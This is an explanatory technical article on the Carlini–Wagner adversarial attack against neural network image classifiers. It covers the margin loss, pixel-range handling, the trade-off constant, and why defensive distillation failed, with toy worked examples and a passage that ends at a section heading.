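# The Carlini–Wagner attack on neural network classifiers: how it searches for the smallest perturbation, and which settings it needs

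## What problem does the Carlini–Wagner attack solve?

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three versions, each measuring the size of a change differently, and tested them on image classifiers. They proposed using the attack to measure robustness, meaning how hard it is to find an input close to the original that the network gets wrong. The L2 version, which measures a change by its Euclidean length, uses gradient descent to lower the sum of the change's squared length and a penalty that stays positive until the network gives the label the attacker chose. The attack repeats the whole run for different values of c, the constant that weights the penalty.

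The L2 version runs a binary search over c rather than over the size of the perturbation (the change added to the input). c affects that size only indirectly, through the perturbation that gradient descent finds for each value of c.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For a grey image with n pixels, the input x is a list of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network computes one raw score per class from these numbers. These scores are the logits, Z(x). A last function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that one can read as probabilities:

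F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

A toy classifier sorts four-pixel images into three classes, "top", "bottom" and "dark". The first two pixels form the top row and the last two form the bottom row. The logit for "top" is twice the sum of the top row, the logit for "bottom" is twice the sum of the bottom row, and the logit for "dark" is always 1. For the image x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7), the logits are 1.6, 2.4 and 1.0, and the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.26, 0.59 and 0.15. The classifier therefore labels the image "bottom", which we assume is correct.

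Cross-entropy measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label. It is minus the natural logarithm of that label's probability, which here is 0.53 for "bottom" and 1.33 for "top". Training a network uses gradient descent to lower this loss for the correct labels. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each adjustable number. Gradient descent moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

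Training adjusts the network's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. In the toy classifier, the lead of "top" over "bottom" is −0.8, and its gradient with respect to the four pixels is (2, 2, −2, −2), so brightening one top pixel by 0.1 raises the lead by 0.2. This gradient is the same for every image because the toy classifier is linear. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so attacks take many small steps.

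Computing such gradients directly requires white-box access, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Carlini and Wagner assume this access throughout. They consider the assumption realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the original model.

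### Adversarial examples and three measures of size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. "Slightly" needs a measure, and Carlini and Wagner use the three that were already common. The L0 norm of a perturbation δ counts the pixels that it changes. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Two perturbations of the toy image show how far these can disagree:

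| Perturbation δ | Changed image x + δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both changes bring "top" level with "bottom", so the slightest further step in the same direction changes the label. Spreading the change over all four pixels gives the smallest perturbation under L2 and L∞, while changing a single pixel gives the smallest under L0. Which perturbation is smallest therefore depends on the chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner do not rank the norms, and they acknowledge that none of them perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

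The smallest perturbation also depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class t, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The toy image is an L2 distance of 0.2 from the class "top". Reaching "dark" requires dimming all four pixels, by 0.15 in the top row and 0.35 in the bottom row, for a distance of 0.54. A perfect untargeted attack would therefore find the smaller distance, 0.2.

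Carlini and Wagner treat the targeted attack as the basic one and report results for the easiest wrong class, a random wrong class and the hardest wrong class. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their attack found average L2 distances of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, respectively, so a distance is hard to interpret without knowing how the target was chosen. One untargeted run could in principle replace separate runs against every wrong class, but Carlini and colleagues note that separate runs sometimes give better results in practice.

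### The smallest perturbation, or the worst one within a budget

With these definitions the problem takes one line. For an image x and a target class t, find the δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is the distance under one of the three norms. The last condition keeps every pixel in its valid range, so that the result is still an image. A method for this problem is a minimum-norm attack. (For an untargeted attack, C(x + δ) = t becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, with y the correct label.)

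A fixed-budget attack swaps the goal and the constraint. It takes a maximum size ε as given and makes the classifier's loss L as large as possible within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this maximisation central to their work on training robust networks. They solved it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and moves the perturbation back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

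On the toy image, a fixed-budget attack that maximizes the lead of "top" over "bottom" within an L2 budget of 0.3 ends at δ = (0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15), where "top" leads by 0.4. It uses the whole budget, although 0.2 would have been enough to reach the boundary. With a budget of 0.1, every attack fails. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks, describes the two families as two ways of resolving the same conflict, which is that a more confident misclassification generally requires a larger perturbation.

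The minimum-norm problem is the harder of the two, and *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty to the constraint. A limit on size is easy to enforce. If δ has length 0.6 and the limit is 0.3, halving δ is enough. There is no comparable rule for moving an arbitrary image to the nearest point that a deep network labels "top", because the set of such points has no simple description.

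Researchers disagree about whether the minimum-norm problem is the right one to solve. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), a study of malware detection, Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued that an attacker should not stop just across the decision boundary, since the defender could undo such an attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. They therefore minimised the detector's score within a maximum distance, which is a fixed-budget attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, goes further and calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. On that view, minimal perturbations measure a classifier's sensitivity, while a security assessment requires attacks of maximum confidence.

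The objection is strong for a real attacker, who gains nothing from stopping at the boundary, but weaker when the goal is to measure robustness. A fixed-budget attack tests robustness at only one value of ε, and the choice of ε can determine which of two models looks better. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that rankings of published defences changed substantially when they moved ε away from its customary value. The minimum distances for all the images show robustness at every ε. Carlini and colleagues point out that one need only sort these distances and move a threshold along them.

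### Why every result is an upper bound

Write m(x) for the true minimum distance of an image x, and d(x) for the distance of the adversarial example that some attack has found. The example exists, so the true minimum cannot be larger than its distance:

d(x) ≥ m(x)

However, an attack can overestimate m(x) by any amount. Suppose an attack on the toy image returns the one-pixel change from the table, at an L2 distance of 0.4. This proves that m(x) is at most 0.4, but not that it is 0.2. If an attack finds nothing, m(x) could still have any value. The toy classifier is simple enough to solve by hand, but Carlini and colleagues describe the exact computation as usually intractable for real networks.

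The error also affects robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε. True robust accuracy counts the images with m(x) > ε, but an evaluation can only count those with d(x) > ε. At ε = 0.3, the toy image would count as robust because its d(x) is 0.4, even though a perturbation slightly larger than 0.2 causes a misclassification. A weak attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but never less.

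A high benchmark score may therefore reflect either a robust model or a poor implementation of the attack. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gave this as a reason for publishing standard implementations of attacks. When Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal conditions, different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks more robust, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

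One way to narrow the gap is to prove a lower bound on m(x), which is sound but, as Carlini and Wagner observe, much harder to carry out. The other is to find smaller adversarial examples, which tightens the upper bound. Scionis and colleagues do this by running a pool of attacks and keeping the smallest distance that any of them finds for each image.

### The predecessor: a weighted sum and a line search

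Minimum-norm attacks on deep networks began with Szegedy and colleagues. According to *Wild Patterns*, they wanted to see what a network had learned, not to study security, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. Their method produced adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied. On one small digit classifier, perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.063 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits barely readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

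To find these perturbations they replaced the condition on the label with a cost:

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss, typically cross-entropy, is small when the network assigns x + δ to the target class. For a given c, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each pixel within its bounds. They then used a line search to repeat the minimisation for other values of c. This procedure gives only an approximate minimum because a neural network's loss is not convex, meaning that its graph does not curve upward everywhere. With a convex loss, it would give the exact minimum.

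Szegedy and colleagues say their line search looks for the smallest c that produces the target label. This seems inconsistent with their formula, in which c multiplies the distance, so a smaller c penalizes distance less and allows a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner restate the aim as finding the c that gives the adversarial example of minimum distance, which fits the problem.

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and the repeated runs from Szegedy and colleagues' method, but replaced the cross-entropy loss with a difference between logits. They also rewrote each pixel as a function of a new variable, chosen so that the pixel always stays in the valid range and the optimiser no longer has to enforce the limits. This let them replace L-BFGS with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step length for each coordinate. Finally, they applied the weight c to the loss instead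 of the distance, so a large c favours misclassification rather than a small perturbation, as it did in Szegedy and colleagues' formula.

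## How does the attack turn the problem into one that gradient descent can solve?

Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes a little whenever a pixel changes a little. The condition C(x + δ) = t offers nothing of the kind, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that varies gradually with the pixels and is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the label t. They then add f to the distance, with a positive weight c:

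minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The weight c stays fixed within each run of gradient descent. In the L2 version, D is the squared length ‖δ‖₂². Squaring does not change which perturbation is smallest, and it gives D a gradient at δ = 0 (the original image), where the plain length has none.

### The margin loss

The function that the attack uses for f compares logits:

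f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum selects the highest-scoring class other than the target. The difference is positive while that class leads, zero when the two tie, and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so once the target leads by κ, called the confidence, a larger lead no longer lowers f. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target ties with the other class. From then on only the distance term has a gradient, so the next iterations shrink the perturbation until the other class is about to lead again. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for their main results.

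An untargeted attack needs the correct class y to lose its lead to any other class, so the roles change:

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ᵧ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} , −κ )

The toy image from the previous section has logits of 1.6 for "top", 2.4 for "bottom" (the correct class) and 1.0 for "dark". Adding δ = (0.15, 0.15, −0.15, −0.15) changes them to 2.2, 1.8 and 1.0.

| Margin loss | Original image | Changed image |
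|---|---|---|
| Target "top", κ = 0 | 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 | 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, cut off at 0 |
| Target "dark", κ = 0 | 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 | 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 |
| Untargeted, κ = 0 | 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 | 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, cut off at 0 |
| Target "top", κ = 1 | 0.8 | −0.4, still above the floor of −1 |

In the second row, the strongest competitor changes from "bottom" to "top". The untargeted loss matches the loss for the target "top" because "top" is the runner-up in the original image. With κ = 1, gradient descent continues until "top" leads by 1, which requires a perturbation of length 0.45 instead of 0.2.

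Carlini and Wagner's paper defines only a targeted attack, but the program that Carlini (2016) published as *l2_attack.py* has a setting that makes the attack targeted or untargeted. The statement in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) that the attack has no untargeted variant is therefore true of the paper but not of the program. The program also adds κ to the loss, which raises the loss's minimum to zero without changing the gradient.

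### Keeping the pixels in range

One constraint is left: every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. The attack removes it by describing each pixel with a new variable w that can take any value:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), or equivalently δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side of the first equation lies between 0 and 1, and the pixel is valid for any value of w. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0. Raising w to 1 brightens the pixel to 0.88, and raising it to 2 brightens it to 0.98.

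Substituting this expression for x + δ gives the full L2 objective, which the attack minimises over w:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The substitution makes pixels near black or white less responsive to changes in w. A small change in w changes a pixel of value p by 2p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, and zero for pure black or white, where w would have to be infinite. Carlini's code avoids infinite values by moving each pixel very slightly towards grey before the conversion. For a black pixel, w then starts at about −7.6 and must rise to about −1.1 before the pixel's brightness reaches 0.1. This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

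Carlini and Wagner compared the substitution with two simpler methods. The first, projection, clips every pixel back into the range from 0 to 1 after each iteration. (PGD does this too, but it also limits the size of the perturbation.) They warn that projection can work poorly with optimisers that carry information from one iteration to the next, because clipping changes the image without updating that information. The second method leaves the pixel values unrestricted and clips them only inside the loss, as f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). If a pixel has reached 1.3, the clipped value stays at 1 whether the pixel moves to 1.2 or 1.4, so the gradient of f for that pixel is zero even where darkening it would help.

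### The optimiser, the starting points and rounding

With no constraints left, any form of gradient descent can minimise the objective. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum (which keeps part of the previous movement) and Adam. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam got there much faster. In the notation of *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026), with w as the variable, one Adam iteration computes the gradient g and then updates three quantities for every coordinate:

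m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − γ · m / (√v + 10⁻⁸)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and γ is the learning rate. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only in early iterations. If the gradient g of one coordinate stays steady, m is close to g and √v is close to its absolute value, so that coordinate of w moves by about γ per iteration, whatever the size of g. Carlini's code sets γ to 0.01.

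This rescaling helps with nearly black or white pixels, whose gradients are small, but it leaves a gradient of exactly zero unchanged. It also doesn't fix a bad balance between the two terms of the objective, because Adam rescales the gradient of their sum.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small move makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner also start from several random points. They draw each point from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. An earlier version of their paper reports that the extra starts made the perturbations 12% smaller on average.

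In the last stage, Carlini and Wagner round every brightness value to the nearest of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store, because the optimiser treats brightness as continuous. Rounding moves a value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that adds up to an L2 change of at most 0.055, which is small next to the attack's average distance of 1.76 for random targets. Rounding can matter more for ImageNet photographs. The network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 268,203 numbers as input, and the average distance for random targets was 0.96. If that distance were spread evenly, each number would change by 0.0019, just under half a level, and rounding would erase the perturbation.

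When rounding damages an adversarial example, Carlini and Wagner repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time by whole levels, and they report that this search never failed. Earlier work could ignore rounding because its perturbations were much larger; a change of 0.1 per pixel is more than 25 levels.

Carlini's L2 program starts every run from the original image instead of using random starts, and it returns unrounded values. A researcher who runs it unmodified is therefore using a slightly simpler attack than the paper describes.

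### Seven candidates for the loss

The margin loss performed best when Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f, each combined with each of the three ways of handling pixel limits, on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each instance, they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 Adam iterations at each. The table gives the mean L2 distance of successful attacks on randomly chosen targets, with the share of attacks that succeeded in brackets. F stands for the softmax probabilities, Z for the logits, and "max" for the largest value among the classes other than t. (·)⁺ means that negative values are replaced with zero, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of this.

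| Loss, as printed | tanh | Clipping inside f | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = −cross-entropy + 1 | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂ = (max F − Fₜ)⁺ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃ = softplus(max F − Fₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄ = (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f₅ = −log(2Fₜ − 2) | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
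| f₆ = (max Z − Zₜ)⁺ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f₇ = softplus(max Z − Zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The loss f₆ is the margin loss with κ = 0. Among the candidates that always succeeded, it gave the smallest distances, or came within 0.01 of them, for easy, random and hard targets. Carlini and Wagner found the same ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The low means for f₂ and f₃ in the tanh column are misleading because more than half of those attacks failed, probably on the harder cases.

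The results give less support to the tanh substitution. With f₆, projection found perturbations about as small as the substitution did: 1.95 against 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.41 against 3.47 for a random one and 5.89 against 6.03 for the hardest. Only clipping inside the loss was clearly worse, with perturbations 12% to 24% larger. The substitution is therefore a convenience that lets any optimiser run unmodified. The predicted problem with combining projection and momentum did not appear here, even though Adam uses momentum.

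Two of the printed formulas cannot be right. Cross-entropy for the target is −log Fₜ, so f₁ equals log Fₜ + 1. This value is 0.9 when the target has a probability of 0.9 and −3.6 when it has a probability of 0.01, so minimising f₁ would drive the image away from the target class. In f₅, 2Fₜ − 2 is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1, so its logarithm is undefined.

The obvious repairs are to reverse the sign of f₁, giving −log Fₜ − 1, and to drop the "−2" in f₅, giving −log(2Fₜ). These two functions differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient everywhere, and gradient descent with the same c would follow the same path on both. But the measured distances are 4.35 for f₁ and 3.58 for f₅, so either at least one of the repairs differs from what Carlini and Wagner ran, or another part of the procedure treated the two losses differently.

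This uncertainty affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, the loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used, the worst performer of the seven. If f₁ is cross-entropy, it found perturbations 25% to 29% larger than the margin loss did under the tanh substitution, but it succeeded every time, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed. If f₅ is also cross-entropy, the gap shrinks to between 2% and 6%. The table gives stronger evidence that losses built directly on probabilities often fail, while those built on logits do not.

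### Why probabilities make a poor loss

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by how the gradient of each loss changes between the original image and the adversarial example. They drew a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability then follows an S-curve that is almost flat near the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

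A loss that is linear in the probability, such as f₄, has the same shape. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. These figures are for f₁, but they say the argument for f₄ is similar. For gradient descent to leave the original image, c must be large enough to make up for the tiny gradient. With a squared distance, descent stalls where twice the length of δ equals c times the gradient of f. For c = 1 and a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, that happens half a millionth of a unit from the start. A c of about a million is enough to move the image away from the start, but it is far too large near the boundary, where the loss swamps the distance term and descent moves quickly towards the target regardless of the size of the perturbation. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average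 constant for f₄ was 10⁶.

This explanation is convincing for f₄, but it does not fit cross-entropy, at least in the standard form. Katzir and Elovici derive that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the loss is computed for that class. For an attack aimed at class t, the gradient with respect to t's logit is therefore Fₜ − 1, which is close to −1 at the original image because Fₜ is close to zero there. The table compares the size of this gradient for three losses in a two-class problem.

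| Lead of the correct class over the target, in logits | f₄ | Cross-entropy | Margin loss, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1 |
| −1 (the target leads) | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |

Far from the boundary, cross-entropy and the margin loss have almost the same gradient. They differ near the boundary and beyond it, where the margin loss's gradient drops to zero while cross-entropy can still fall. The earlier version of the paper gives an explanation that fits this pattern better: gradient descent can lower the cross-entropy by making the perturbation much larger, so it finds adversarial examples that are strong but far from the original input. A good choice of c can limit that effect, which may be why the measured penalty for f₁ is about a quarter rather than several-fold.

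### Defensive distillation

The more serious weakness of softmax-based losses is numerical, and it explains why defensive distillation appeared to work. Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others had proposed this defence in 2015. It adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. To classify new images, the defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1.

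Training divides every logit by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner measured this in an earlier note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). On MNIST with T = 100, the sum of the absolute values of the logits averaged 5.8 for a standard network and 482 for a distilled one. Once the temperature returns to 1, these logits are no longer scaled down, and the softmax assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

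Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100 has the same effect. They become 160, 240 and 100, and the label is still "bottom". The probability of "top" falls from 0.26 to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The probability of "dark" falls to about 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The probability of "bottom" is stored as exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients of real distilled networks usually round to zero in the same way.

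In this example, the margin loss for "top" goes from 0.8 to 80, and its gradient becomes 100 times as large but keeps its direction. Dividing c by 100 restores the original objective exactly. Because the attack searches for c anyway, the defence doesn't protect against it.

Carlini and Wagner also showed that the loss was why the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks. The attack worked once Carlini and Wagner switched it to the logit-based loss and changed nothing else. They add that dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax would also fix the attack.

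Logits alone are not enough. Distillation stopped even the version of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) that computes its gradients from logits. JSMA changes a few pixels at a time, looking for pixels that raise the target's logit while lowering the sum of all the others. It therefore rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the least likely class has no influence on the label. Larger logits magnify such errors. The margin loss avoids them because it compares the target's logit only with the largest of the others.

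In their earlier note, Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T, taking gradients after the softmax, and slightly changing the rule for choosing pixels. The repair raised its success rate on a distilled MNIST network from 0.45% to 96.4%, and the repaired attack changed 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network, so the distilled network was no harder to attack.

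The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the defence also mitigates this attack. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this, found that dividing the logits by T did not help the attack, and wrote that they could not explain why it failed.

Katzir and Elovici reached a different result with the targeted form of the same method. They trained networks to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled them at T = 30. The defence blocked the untargeted fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, but the targeted versions of both succeeded, as did the Carlini–Wagner attack. Katzir and Elovici's gradient formula explains the difference. An untargeted attack uses the gradient for the correct class, Fᵧ − 1, which vanishes as Fᵧ approaches 1, while a targeted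 attack uses the gradient for the target class, Fₜ − 1, which approaches −1. They conclude that the Carlini–Wagner attack defeats distillation because it is targeted, and that its sophistication matters little.

That conclusion goes too far. The untargeted margin loss also has a full-size gradient on a distilled network, since it never passes through the softmax. The two groups also disagree about whether targeted attacks with cross-entropy work, because Carlini and Wagner count them among those that failed. Implementation could explain this disagreement. A program that first computes Fₜ, rounds it to zero and then takes its logarithm has no usable gradient, while one that computes cross-entropy directly from the logits gets a gradient of −1. The two experiments also differed in temperature and number of classes, and no experiment in the work cited here separates these causes.

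### How much distillation changed the distances

All three versions of the attack succeeded on every distilled network, but they needed somewhat larger perturbations. These are the mean distances that Carlini and Wagner report for random targets:

| Norm and dataset | Standard network | Distilled network, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
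| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner describe this as almost no added value. That is fair for MNIST and for L0, where the increases range from 12% to 25%, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. Even so, these distances are tiny. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number by fewer than three of the 256 levels.

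Raising the temperature did not make networks more robust. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between the temperature and the mean L2 distance of the adversarial examples. The original work on MNIST had suggested that robustness grew steadily with temperature, because the success rate of JSMA fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

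Two of the defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They write that their method can be evaded and attribute this to gradient masking, in which the defence destroys the gradients that certain attacks need but does not remove the adversarial examples.

The same numerical fault has since appeared in networks that had not been distilled. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 defence on which the gradient of cross-entropy was zero for almost every pixel. PGD with that loss was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels. They point out that the margin loss also depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients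 too.

Van den Beemt and colleagues found that the softmax explained another apparent gain in robustness. Earlier research had reported that networks became robust if training continued long after they had fitted their data. With cross-entropy training, the logits keep growing until the largest softmax probability rounds to 1. When the researchers shrank a CIFAR-10 network's logits so that no two differed by more than 20 and ran PGD again, almost no robust accuracy remained. On small MNIST networks, training with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers prevented the effect.

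### Confidence and transfer

The parameter κ provides a second way to attack a distilled network, without using its gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another. Carlini and Wagner reasoned that an example should transfer more often if the first network misclassifies it by a wide margin than if it lies just across that network's decision boundary.

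They tested this by raising κ from 0 to 40. For the baseline, they trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked only the first. The share of examples that also fooled the second rose linearly up to κ = 20 and then stayed close to 100%. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. Carlini and Wagner recommend this procedure as a general test of defences, since it works even when a defence blocks gradients entirely.

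Because κ is measured in logits, its effect depends on the scale of a network's logits. A lead of 40 is very large for a network whose ten logits have absolute values summing to 5.8 on average, but unremarkable for one where they sum to 482. In the toy classifier, κ = 1 raises the required L2 distance from 0.2 to 0.45. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the same κ raises it only to 0.2025.

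A higher confidence setting, κ, does not always help the attacker. Papernot and McDaniel revised their defence by adding an extra class for suspicious inputs and training the network to use it where its predictions were uncertain. The revised network was still vulnerable to an optimisation attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's when κ was between 2 and 2.5.

Cross-entropy is poorly suited to producing large leads because its gradient fades once the probabilities of the other classes approach zero, so the target's lead stops growing (*Logit Margin Matters*, 2023). That paper looks for ways to keep increasing the lead throughout the attack so that targeted examples transfer better. The margin loss does this up to the lead κ specifies, but the perturbation is then no longer the smallest.

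## What does the trade-off constant do, and what is the search looking for?

The trade-off constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes missing margin relative to the perturbation's squared length. If the target's logit trails the strongest other logit by 1, the penalty term adds c to the objective. Gradient descent minimizes the sum of this penalty and the squared length. When c is too low, closing the gap would add more squared length than it removes in penalty, so the run settles on a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged. The binary search looks for the lowest c at which a run succeeds.

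### A linear example

The following example is an invention for illustration, not taken from any paper, and is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that another class leads the target by 3 logits on the original image, and that a perturbation δ reduces this lead by a·δ, where a is a fixed vector of length 2. With κ = 0, the objective is

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(0, 3 − a·δ)

A perturbation of a given length reduces the lead most if it points along a, so only its length r remains to be chosen. The objective becomes r² + c · max(0, 3 − 2r). The two classes tie at r = 1.5, which is the true minimum distance.

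Before the tie, the objective has slope 2r − 2c, so its lowest point is at r = c if c is below 1.5. With c = 1, the run ends at length 1, and the other class still leads by 1. After the tie, the loss is zero and only r² is left, so the objective rises with r. For every c of 1.5 or more, the lowest point is therefore at r = 1.5. Raising c to a million makes the slope before the tie steeper but does not move the lowest point.

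For an initial lead of m, the threshold is c* = 2m/‖a‖², which is 2 · 3/4 = 1.5 here. A positive confidence κ raises it to 2(m + κ)/‖a‖², because the target must lead by κ. With κ = 1, the threshold is 2 and the optimal length is also 2. If c is between 1.5 and 2, the attack changes the label but does not reach the required lead of κ.

The table compares this objective with two variants. One uses the smooth loss softplus(3 − 2r) − log 2, which was candidate f₇ in Carlini and Wagner's test. The other uses the length r instead of r². Each entry is the length of the optimal perturbation, and the boundary is at 1.5.

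| c | Margin loss, squared length | Softplus loss, squared length | Margin loss, plain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 3.20 | 1.50 |

### The threshold in a real network

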